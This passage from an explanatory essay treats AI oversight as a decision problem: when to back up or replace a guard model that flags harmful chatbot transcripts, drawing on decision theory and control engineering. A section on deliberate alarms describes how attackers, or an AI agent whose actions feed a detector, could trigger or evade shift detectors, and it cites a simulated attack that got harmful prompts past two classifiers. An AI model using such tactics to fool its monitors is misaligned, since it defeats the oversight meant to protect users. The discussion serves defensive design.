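If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a review, adding the rule saves money even on a normal day. The rule catches eight harmful transcripts that the guard model misses but requires 2,905 extra reviews, so it is worthwhile once a miss costs more than about 363 times as much as a review. An operator with stakes this high should run the rule permanently instead of waiting for a trigger.

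The threshold for replacement falls much less. Replacing the guard model lets through 25 more harmful transcripts on a normal day and stops 20 more after a shift, so the operator has to be at least 56% sure of a shift before replacing it, however bad a miss is.

People who disagree about the cost of a miss may still agree on what to do. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing the options over a range of thresholds. They judged that most men's thresholds for a biopsy would lie between 10% and 40%, and found that using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy did better throughout that range than biopsying everyone or no one. In the running example, if the probability of a harmful shift is 67%, adding the rule is right for any cost above about 118, so a safety team that puts the cost at 1,000 and a finance team that puts it at 150 would both add it.

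### Turning an alarm into a probability

Suppose the company has just launched a feature, and experience suggests a 10% chance that it has caused a harmful shift. A detector raises an alarm after 90% of harmful shifts, and 5% of the time when there has been none. In 1,000 such launches, 100 would cause a harmful shift, and 90 of those would set off the alarm. The other 900 would set off 45 false alarms. An alarm therefore means a harmful shift in 90 of 135 cases, or 67%. That probability is high enough to add the rule but not to replace the guard model.

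The result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. In Leong's tests, that rate rose 5.4-fold on more varied traffic. The same increase here would raise it from 5% to 27%. Only 27% of alarms would then indicate a harmful shift, which is barely enough to justify adding the rule.

Comparing that alarm with having no detector at all shows how little the alarm is worth. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* does this for classifiers that screen patients for opioid misuse, comparing each one with treating everyone and with treating no one. The table gives the same comparison for the launch.

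| Policy | Average daily cost |
|---|---|
| Never add the rule | 5,975 |
| Always add it | 6,782 |
| Add it after an alarm (5% false alarms) | 5,703 |
| Add it after an alarm (27% false alarms) | 5,961 |

The better detector saves 272 a day compared with never adding the rule, and the worse one saves about 13.

The starting probability matters just as much. On an ordinary day, the chance that a harmful shift has just happened might be one in a thousand. An alarm from the same detector, with a 5% false alarm rate, would raise that to only 1.8%. The alarm justifies adding the rule if the chance beforehand was at least about 2%, and replacing the guard model if it was at least about 16%. So it is reasonable to act on an alarm after a launch, when a shift is more likely, and ignore the same alarm on an ordinary day.

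The false alarm rate must also include alarms caused by harmless changes, since the detector responds to changed scores rather than lost accuracy. Suppose the launch has a 20% chance of changing the traffic harmlessly, in addition to the 10% chance of a harmful shift, and 80% of harmless changes set off the alarm. The probability of a harmful shift after an alarm falls from 67% to 32%.

An operator whose only option is to replace the guard model may prefer a detector that misses more shifts but rarely raises a false alarm. Leong tested one that makes imaginary bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of unshifted streams, but on the two larger guard models it caught only 57% to 77% of shifts. With 60% detection and 1% false alarms, an alarm would raise the probability of a shift from 10% to 87%, enough to justify replacing the model. Real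 false alarm rates would probably be higher, since Leong built the unshifted streams from the same 500 scores that the detector used as its reference.

### Checking before switching

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds on the probability of disease for cases where a doctor can order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

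As a test, the operator could run the simple rule in the background, have reviewers read the sample of 500 disagreements described earlier, and add the rule if three or more of those transcripts are harmful. On the assumptions above, reviewers would find at least three about 92% of the time after the shift and 16% of the time if nothing had changed.

If the decision will stand for ten days, reading the sample first is best when the probability of a harmful shift is between about 7% and 75%. If it will stand for only one day, the 500 reviews are harder to justify, and the range narrows to between 20% and 43%. These figures leave out the harm done during the hours it takes to read the sample. An alarm that leaves the probability at 27% is a reason to start reading, because 27% is within both ranges. Finding three or more harmful transcripts would raise the probability to 68%, and finding fewer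 would lower it to about 3%.

Adding the rule produces the same evidence, because reviewers then read all the transcripts on which the two systems disagree. If the guard model has failed, they would find about 33 harmful transcripts a day that it had passed, compared with about eight if it hasn't. An operator who adds the rule by mistake can therefore find out within a day or two, at a cost of 1,305 a day. This is another reason to add the rule on fairly weak evidence.

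### Ski rental

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys computer science research on how far to trust a prediction that may be badly wrong. It compares an algorithm's cost with the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. Consistency is the ratio of these two costs that the algorithm guarantees when the prediction is exactly right, and robustness is the ratio it guarantees however wrong the prediction is.

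The standard example is a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 100. With hindsight, the skier would buy at once if the season lasted at least 100 days and otherwise rent throughout. An untuned rule, which uses no forecast, is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. With this rule, the skier never pays more than twice the hindsight optimum, and no rule that fixes the purchase day in advance can guarantee a clearly lower multiple.

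Now suppose a forecaster predicts the length of the season. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, begin with a skier who trusts the forecast completely. The skier buys on the first day if the forecast is 100 days or more, and otherwise never buys. This is the best possible choice if the forecast is right, but if a season forecast to be short turns out to be very long, the skier keeps paying rent until it ends.

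Their solution uses a trust setting λ between 0 and 1, where a lower number means more trust. The skier buys on day 100λ if the forecast is for a long season and on day 100/λ if it is for a short one. With λ at 0.5, these are days 50 and 200. The table shows what the skier pays.

| Forecast | Actual season | Best possible | Complete trust | λ = 0.5 | Untuned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 300 days | 100 | 100 | 149 | 199 |
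| 300 days | 50 days | 50 | 100 | 149 | 50 |
| 50 days | 50 days | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 days | 1,000 days | 100 | 1,000 | 299 | 199 |

With λ at 0.5, the skier pays at most 1.5 times the optimum if the forecast is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong. In general, the two limits are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ. The second limit is so high because the season may end on the day the skier buys. Lowering λ to 0.1 changes the limits to 1.1 and 11.

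Wei and Zhang proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) that rules without randomness can't avoid this trade-off when the purchase price is large. More detailed forecasts don't remove it either. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that even when a forecast gives a probability for every possible season length, any algorithm that does very well when the forecast is right must sometimes do much worse when it is wrong. But algorithms can still make better use of the extra detail. In *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026), the skier chooses the purchase day partly at random and pays less under a correct forecast than with the earlier randomised method, with the same worst-case limit of 1.7 times the optimum.

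These guarantees don't account for how likely the forecast is to be right. Anyone who knows that probability can use it to do better, much as the operator does with the threshold formula. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes an analysis by Benomar and Perchet that assumes the probability of the forecast falling on the correct side of the purchase price is known, and chooses λ to minimize expected cost.

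Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, object that the usual guarantees are too pessimistic because they cover the worst possible forecast as well as the worst season. They tailor the guarantee to the forecast the skier receives. For example, if the forecast is for 50 days, planning to buy on day 100 instead of day 200 costs nothing extra when the forecast is right. When it is wrong, the earlier date limits the cost to twice the optimum instead of three times. However, a slightly wrong forecast can cost more. A skier told to expect 90 days who skis for 120 would have paid 120 under the day-200 plan, but pays 199 by buying on day 100.

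### Where the analogy with oversight stops

The ski rental results support giving a fitted system partial trust, but an operator can't rely on their guarantees. Mathematicians have proved that a skier following the untuned rule never spends more than twice the optimum in any possible season. The 55% recall of the operator's simple rule is only an assumption, and a new kind of harm could reduce it to zero. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that running a baseline next to a learned system does not give the combination a proven limit on its worst-case performance.

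The skier also knows each morning whether the season is still going, while the operator may not learn for weeks which transcripts were harmful. In the ski rental method, the skier sets λ before knowing how good the forecast is. Adjusting λ along the way would require timely evidence of the forecast's quality and a separate proof that the adjustment works.

Buying skis is a single decision, but a guard model makes 100,000 a day. In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) study longer sequences of decisions. Their method follows each prediction with a fixed probability and otherwise does what an ordinary algorithm would have done. The guarantee covers every stretch of the sequence, so a separate party can monitor the predictor's accuracy and adjust the level of trust when it changes. This setup is much closer than the ski example to that of an operator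 with a shift detector. But Dallot and colleagues assume that each prediction goes wrong independently of the others, and a guard model that has never seen a new attack will probably miss it every time.

### When nobody can defend a probability

After an entirely new kind of agent is first released, people may have no good grounds for saying whether the chance of a harmful shift is 5% or 50%. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. There is no agreed way to handle it. Sunstein (2024), a Harvard law professor who has worked on the problem for years, describes the end of the essay *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* as a "mildly desperate" request for help.

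A worst-case rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An option's regret in a given situation is how much worse its outcome is than the best option's. A regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies both rules to the running example and adds a situation in which neither system catches anything.

| | No shift | Guard model fails | Both fail | Highest cost | Largest regret |
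|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 5,079 | 14,034 | 20,999 | 20,999 | 3,670 |
| Simple rule alone | 12,052 | 12,052 | 22,997 | 22,997 | 6,973 |
| Both | 6,384 | 10,364 | 23,896 | 23,896 | 2,897 |

The regret rule favors adding the simple rule. The worst-case rule favors keeping the guard model alone, because it is at least cheap to run if nothing works. If we leave out the situation in which both fail, the worst-case rule also favors adding the simple rule, so its result depends on how bad a situation the list includes.

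If the operator can't add the rule and must choose one system or the other, the two methods give different answers even without that extra situation. Under the worst-case rule, the operator replaces the guard model, because the worst case is then 12,052 a day instead of 14,034. Under the regret rule, the operator keeps it, because an unneeded replacement wastes 6,973 a day and a needed one saves only 1,982.

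The main objection to worst-case rules is that they cost too much. Over 100 days, ten of them after a shift, the guard model alone would cost about 597,000 and the simple rule alone about 1,205,000. The worst-case rule would choose the simple rule even if the shift affected only one day in a million, because it does not account for how often each condition occurs.

Treating every situation as equally likely makes the decision depend on how someone divides up the situations, so this alternative is less neutral than it looks. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) gives an example in which one option is worth 8 or 2, depending on the situation, and another is worth 1 or 7. With equal probabilities, the first is better on average, by 5 to 4. If someone splits the second situation into two identical ones, the averages reverse and the second option is better. Similarly, an operator who lists "no shift"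 and "harmful shift" gets a 50% chance of a shift and keeps the guard model. One who lists "no shift" and four kinds of harmful shift gets 80%, just enough to replace it.

Engineers and policy analysts often use robust satisficing, which looks for an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine this approach in *Tough enough?* and describe a climate policy study that compared taxes and subsidies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions to find a policy with low regret in most of them. They found no guidance on how small the regret has to be, so decision-makers presumably set the limit themselves. If the operator accepts a regret of up to 3,000 a day, only adding the rule passes in all three situations. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the approach relies on hidden probabilities after all, since counting the futures in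 which a policy does well comes close to treating them as equally likely.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further, arguing that all rules for deciding without probabilities are terrible and that people can always assign probabilities. This seems too strong if it means that a whole company should accept one precise number. But the operator rarely needs one. If everyone's estimate lies between 30% and 70%, the operator should add the rule but not replace the guard model, whichever estimate is best. If the estimates range from 10% to 60%, the threshold for adding the rule lies inside the range, and reading 500 transcripts will probably help more than further argument about principles.

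### Alarms that someone causes on purpose

People may change their behaviour to affect which oversight rule is in force, whereas the skier's choice of rule doesn't affect the weather. Anyone who can send a chatbot enough unusual but harmless messages may be able to set off a shift detector. An AI agent may be able to do the same if its own actions feed an anomaly detector. If the alarm replaces the guard model with a simple rule that the attacker knows how to get past, the fallback makes the attack easier.

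Auction designers face a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues note that two sets of auction rules may each reward honest bidding, but switching between them can remove that incentive if a bidder can influence which set applies.

Adding the simple rules is much safer here than replacing the guard model with them, because the guard model keeps flagging whatever it flagged before. The attacker can still overload the reviewers unless the reviewers read the guard model's flags first.

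Frequent false alarms triggered on purpose also make real ones less informative, and staff may begin to ignore the detector. An attacker may instead prefer to avoid triggering it. Leong simulated an attacker with full access to two related classifiers, whose disagreement was supposed to reveal attacks. For 11 of 20 prompts, the attacker got both classifiers to score the harmful prompt below 0.5.

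The operator can make this kind of manipulation harder by limiting how much any one account contributes to the detector's statistics. Before replacing the guard model, the operator should also require evidence that outsiders can't easily produce, such as a recent model update or labels from a random sample of transcripts. For the most serious harms, no alarm should make oversight more permissive.

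## Handing over to a simpler controller and back: methods from control engineering

An operator can use the cost thresholds to decide when to switch to a simple rule, but not how to switch safely or when to switch back. Engineers who build controllers for aircraft, vehicles and factories have worked on both problems for decades. A controller measures something, such as an aircraft's pitch, and adjusts something else, such as its elevators, to keep the measurement near a target. Engineers usually design the controller around a mathematical model of the machine. The real machine may behave differently from the model, just as new data may differ from the past data used to fit a monitor.

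### Optimal for the model, fragile in reality

By the 1970s engineers could calculate the best controller for a given model. The standard method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, uses a filter to estimate the machine's state from noisy measurements, then chooses the adjustment that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort.

A controller also needs a stability margin, which is how far the machine can differ from the model before the controller's corrections make errors grow instead of shrink. If sensors measure the full state directly, so that no filter is needed, the optimal controller has a guaranteed margin. It stays stable even if the machine responds only a little more than half as strongly as the model predicts.

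In 1978 John Doyle, an engineer at Honeywell, proved with a single counterexample that this guarantee disappears when the controller relies on the filter. Suppose the machine responds m times as strongly as the model predicts. In Doyle's example, the controller becomes unstable once m exceeds

1 + 1 / [(2 + √(4 + q))(2 + √(4 + σ))],

where q is the weight on errors and σ is the assumed strength of random disturbances.

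| q and σ | Extra response that makes the controller unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

A designer who puts more weight on accuracy and expects more noise gets a controller that tolerates less error in its model of the machine. A PID controller, a simpler design with three settings, can be tuned for the same machine so that in theory it stays stable however strongly the machine responds.

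Doyle's proof shows that optimal controllers can be fragile, not that they usually are. Designers have to check each one, because a controller that is optimal for the model isn't guaranteed to work on a machine that differs slightly from it. Similarly, a guard model's accuracy on its validation data doesn't limit how much recall it can lose on other data.

### Controllers that retune themselves

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it runs. By the late 1970s several researchers had proved that such controllers were stable, assuming the designer knew the basic structure of the machine. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when the machine has fast responses that the designer's model leaves out, as every physical machine does.

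They found that the controller's settings can drift. In the simplest algorithm they studied, a setting changes at a rate equal to a measured signal multiplied by the current error. Suppose a vibration that the controller can't remove adds a wave to both. If the two waves are in step, their product is never negative, so the setting keeps moving in the same direction. In one simulation, a setting drifted until the system became unstable, and someone watching only the output would have had little warning because it had settled into what looked like a small, steady oscillation.

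Smaller disturbances only delay the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a remaining disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause instability. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers couldn't use the existing algorithms with confidence.

The paper prompted discussion and research, so when Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues published a version in a journal in 1985, the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Engineers later modified the algorithms to counteract the instabilities, and a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins and wide industrial use among the later developments. Adaptation can therefore be made much safer, but a proof of stability applies only if its assumptions about the machine are true.

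### The Simplex architecture

Simplex lets an unproven controller run but keeps a proven one ready to take over. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it so that companies could upgrade control software without stopping a factory (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). In one of their anecdotes, a line manager refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down.

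To solve this problem, Sha and colleagues pair two systems that may produce different outputs, provided that both meet the safety requirements. For example, an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin can each keep passengers alive, although the cabin is more comfortable. Taking a majority vote among several computers doesn't solve the problem, because upgrading a minority of them has no effect, and if the company upgrades the majority, a bug in the upgrade brings down the system.

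Simplex repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, proposes a command.
2. The switching logic predicts the state that this command would produce by the next check.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the switching logic discards the command and the baseline controller takes over.

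The baseline's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. The region contains no unsafe states, and if the baseline acts from any state in it, the next state is also in the region. So if the baseline takes over while the system is in the region, the system never leaves it.

The switching logic doesn't have to test whether the advanced controller's command is good. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. A company has a fast sorting program it can't verify and a slow one it can. It runs the fast one, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program does the job. An exact answer check works the same way, but most oversight has no such easy test of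 correctness.

Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Sha calls the older laws simple because engineers understand them thoroughly, not because they are untuned. An untuned oversight rule may be easier to state than the 747's control laws, but it lacks a comparable record of use.

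Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that many designs assume the baseline controller has been verified, and that all safety guarantees are lost if it hasn't. Verification also tends to underestimate the set of states from which the baseline can recover, so the baseline takes over when it doesn't need to. Their system tries to prove more states safe while it runs, so that it doesn't repeat the same needless switch.

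Even a proven baseline can become outdated. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. A regime shift could likewise make a simple oversight rule stop working.

### Why the switch must come before the limit

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, applies Simplex to a simulated rover that must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles. The rover's baseline controller starts by braking as hard as possible. A rover moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 0.2 metres at this rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared.

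| Distance from the obstacle when braking starts | Distance after stopping |
|---|---|
| 0.49 m | 0.29 m |
| 0.41 m | 0.21 m |
| 0.37 m | 0.17 m |
| 0.20 m | 0 m |

If the baseline took over only when the rover reached the 0.2-metre limit, the rover would stop just as it touched the obstacle. Phan and colleagues therefore set the boundary at 0.41 metres for a rover at top speed, which includes a centimetre in case part of an obstacle sticks out into the blind spot between two sensors. The switching logic also has to allow for the 0.08 metres the rover covers between checks. At 0.45 metres the rover is still inside the recoverable region, but by the next check it would be at 0.37 metres, too close to stop in time.

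Less frequent checks require an earlier switch. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, prove this kind of rule for drones. In one example, a drone sidesteps another one flying towards it. If both fly at up to V, the drone accelerates sideways at A, and checks are at most τ seconds apart, the sidestep must begin before the gap between them shrinks to

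D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

where D is the required separation. With invented values of 50 metres for D, 20 metres per second for V and 4 metres per second squared for A, the sidestep takes 5 seconds. The drone must start it at 250 metres if checks are continuous, and at 290 metres if they are a second apart.

A backup can also be safe but slow. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing designs for setting no deadline for the backup to correct the system's course.

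The operator of a guard model can do a similar calculation with missed transcripts in place of metres. After the shift in the running example, the guard model misses 45 more harmful transcripts a day than before. Suppose the company will accept at most 300 extra misses before the simple rule is running, and reviewers need two days of briefing. Those two days add 90 misses, so the alarm must come within about four and a half days of the shift. The CUSUM detector on daily flag counts takes about six days, which is too slow. If the reviewers were briefed in advance, the company could wait more than six days for the alarm, and the detector would be fast enough.

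### Doing without a verified baseline

Engineers often can't verify a baseline controller, especially for machines with complicated physics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with a check on each plan. The advanced controller proposes a single command, and the baseline adds further commands that should bring the system to a state it can hold indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. A decision module then simulates the complete plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

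The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and the module only ever switches to another safe plan. It therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers produce nonsense.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the checks added and a required separation of 1,500 feet, no two aircraft came closer than 1,602 feet. The method also kept 15 aircraft apart, exceeding the required separation by half a foot.

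It interfered less when the danger was smaller. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which took them a long way off course. With the checks, the aircraft flew straighter and passed within 1,600 feet of each other.

The decision module needs an accurate model of the machine, although Mehmood and colleagues argue that ordinary control theory does too. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues add in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that the method is a poor fit if the checks often run out of time, because the machine then spends too long on stored plans.

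Part of this idea could work for AI agents that act on software. A company could let an agent change a database only while the database has a recent backup that someone has successfully restored. The company could then be confident of recovering deleted data without having to prove that the agent or its monitor is reliable.

### Switching back

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the original Simplex design on equipment for making semiconductors. In this design, the baseline keeps control until a person re-enables the advanced controller. This is safe but can keep the system from doing its job. A rover that has braked for an obstacle may never reach its target, and a company that has halted its chatbot eventually needs to restart it.

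Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline is in control, then switches back automatically. During retraining, the network keeps producing commands that aren't carried out, an arrangement engineers call shadow mode. The software simulates what each command would have done, gives a large penalty to any that would have left the recoverable region, and updates the network. Control returns to the network when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary, or when a simulation predicts that the network won't trigger another switch soon.

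The baseline had to take over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues tested the network without its baseline on the same 1,000 starting positions before and after retraining. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for 3 million steps helped less, probably because the updates during fallback concentrated on situations the network handled badly.

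In a simulated artificial pancreas, the baseline controller turns off the insulin pump. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after just 61 updates. But Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained it, so it had a lot of room to improve. In the rover experiment, the obstacles were the same in training and testing. These are good results for a known environment with an accurate simulator, but neither experiment involved an abrupt change in conditions.

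In another of their experiments, they trained networks to balance a pendulum. Some networks learned only from safe commands, because the software replaced every dangerous one with the baseline's choice. Others also learned from their own dangerous commands, which were penalized. All 1,000 test runs of the first kind ended in a dangerous command, and none of the second kind did. A team repairing a guard model during a fallback should therefore record what the model would have decided, including its mistakes, instead of training it only to imitate the simple rule.

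### Evidence for returning

The end of an alarm is poor evidence that a guard model works again. A detector that compares recent scores with a reference will stop raising the alarm if someone updates the reference to match the new traffic, even if the guard model still misses most of the harm.

If the simple rule has been running alongside the guard model, the operator has better evidence of whether a repair has worked, because the disagreements that can reveal a failure can also show a recovery. In the running example, a successful repair should reduce the number of harmful transcripts that the rule flags and the guard model passes from about 33 a day to about eight. The rule can't reveal harm that it misses, so the operator should also check a random sample of transcripts before dropping the rule.

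### Separate thresholds and minimum stays

A system that leaves a controller and returns to it at the same threshold can flip back and forth when the evidence is close to that threshold. Engineers avoid this with hysteresis, which means requiring stronger evidence to return than to stay. At top speed, the rover switches to the baseline at 0.41 metres from an obstacle but doesn't switch back until the distance is 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance it can travel in five time steps.

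In the running example, the operator should add the simple rule when the probability of a harmful shift is above 26%. Suppose the estimate changes from day to day as shown below. The operator can either add and remove the rule at 26%, or add it above 26% and remove it only below 10%.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful shift | 20% | 28% | 25% | 29% | 24% | 31% | 25% | 27% | 22% | 8% |
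| Rule in use, one threshold | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rule in use, two thresholds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

With one threshold, the operator adds the rule four times in ten days. If each start costs 5,000 in briefing and disruption, the starts cost 20,000 in total. With two thresholds, the operator adds the rule only once, for 5,000. The rule then also runs on days 3, 5, 7 and 9, when the estimate is slightly too low to justify it, but this adds only about 440 to the expected cost. The single threshold therefore costs more over the ten days, even though it gives the right decision for each day on its own.

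A minimum stay keeps the fallback running for a set time, whatever the evidence. It doesn't prevent all the flipping on its own. With one threshold and a minimum stay of five days, the operator would add the rule on day 2, remove it on day 7 and add it again on day 8. A minimum stay is more useful against a single misleading reading. If a quiet weekend pushed the estimate for day 4 down to 5%, it would stop an operator with two thresholds from removing the rule too early. Ideally the stay lasts until the first reliable labels arrive.

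These delays should apply only to the return. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) penalizes frequent switching in a self-driving car, except when the car is deciding whether to hand over to its safety controller, because a delay then could cause a crash. When deciding whether to return, the car has time to simulate many possible futures, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults.

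They compared this planned return with switching to whichever controller looks better at the moment. They ran each design 30 times around each of four simulated tracks.

| Runs not completed, out of 120 | Cameras working | Central camera covered |
|---|---|---|
| Neural controller alone | 32 | 72 |
| Safety controller alone | 30 | 30 |
| Switch to safety controller, no return | 31 | 31 |
| Short-sighted return | 3 | 33 |
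| Planned return | 1 | 6 |

Both ways of returning control did well with working cameras, though planning reduced the average number of returns from about 3.3 to 1.9 per run. They differed in completed runs when the camera failed permanently. The short-sighted design often gave control back to a neural controller that was no longer getting reliable images. The planned design returned control almost as often on average but seems to have done so at better moments.

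Luo and colleagues had not verified the safety controller. All 30 of its failures came on one track, which it never completed and where the neural controller failed only once. Staying with a cautious controller indefinitely is therefore not always the safe choice.

### The X-15 and Air France 447

Two aircraft accidents show what can go wrong around a handover. In one, an adaptive controller stayed on after it had become dangerous. In the other, the automation handed over control as designed, but the crew could not cope with the situation they took over.

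One of the three X-15 experimental rocket planes had an adaptive flight control system. On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance made that aircraft harder to control as it climbed to 266,000 feet, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. It drifted off its heading and began to spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive. As the air thickened, the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate, and it broke up, killing Adams.

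Such a system must make large corrections in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect, and smaller ones in thick air. Here the corrections stayed too large. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reproduced the behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the original controller, which supports the view that it contributed to the loss.

The adaptive system was one of several causes. The official accident board also blamed distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo, and the electrical fault had added to Adams's workload. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, so ground staff didn't realise how far it had turned. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the crash as the only fatal accident of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, so it is evidence of how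 such a system can fail, but not that it often does.

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a simpler mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling.

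This fallback was reasonable, since the protection depends on knowing the speed. But the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, and they had not trained to do that with unreliable speed readings. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

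The stall warning added to the confusion. The software rejected measurements when the indicated speed fell very low, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the speed rose and the warning came back. An oversight system that treats missing scores as safe could mislead reviewers in the same way.

People who review transcripts have more than four minutes, but a fallback can also make their work harder without warning. In the running example, adding the rule after the shift raises the number of flagged transcripts from 1,034 to about 3,960 a day. The share of flagged transcripts that are harmful falls from about one in 13 before the shift to about one in 58, and some of the harm may be of a kind the reviewers have never seen. Reviewers used to the guard model's flags may well start passing everything.

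The handover message should tell reviewers what has changed, which scores they can no longer trust and which flags to read first. It should also explain why so many flags will be false, or reviewers may decide that the rule is broken. Some reviewers should regularly read transcripts that the guard model passed, so that they can still recognise harm without its help.

### Where the analogy fails

An engineer can use physics to calculate the rover's braking distance before it moves, but no comparable formula predicts what users will send a chatbot tomorrow or how an AI agent will respond to a new tool. The rover's sensors report its position ten times a second, while reliable labels for transcripts may take weeks. An operator can copy the two thresholds and the minimum stay, but has to set their values from estimated costs and error rates.

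Oversight also has no proven recoverable region, whereas a system using Simplex stays safe once the baseline takes over inside its recoverable region. The simple rule in the running example misses 45 of every 100 harmful transcripts from the day it starts, and a new kind of attack could make it miss far more. Calling it a baseline shouldn't give anyone the confidence engineers have in a verified one.

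Finally, some harm can't be reversed. The artificial pancreas, for example, can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so its switching logic has to block a dose that would cause dangerously low blood sugar later, even if the patient's level is still normal. Similarly, an allowlist or a fixed limit should check an AI agent's irreversible actions before they happen, instead of leaving them to a monitor that reads the transcript afterwards. Sending a copy of a database to someone else is one such action, whereas deleting the database can be reversed if there is a tested backup.

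## Adapting the fitted system instead of replacing it

Simple rules recover quickly after a break mainly because they adapt, and a fitted system can be made to adapt too. A guard model with an outdated threshold may still rank harmful transcripts above harmless ones. An operator who replaces it with a cruder rule loses that ranking, so it may be better to keep the model and adjust it. How well this works depends mostly on how soon the operator gets labels from the new regime.

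### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into sets of plausible labels. For a guard model, the set can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and in the last two cases a person decides. The method uses a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Each example's error is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label.

Suppose nine calibration transcripts have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and the company wants sets that include the correct label 80% of the time. The cut-off is the eighth smallest error, 0.60. If the model gives a new transcript a 30% probability of being unsafe, the label "safe" has an error of 0.30 and goes into the set. The label "unsafe" has an error of 0.70 and stays out. If the probability is 50%, both labels have an error of 0.50, so both go in.

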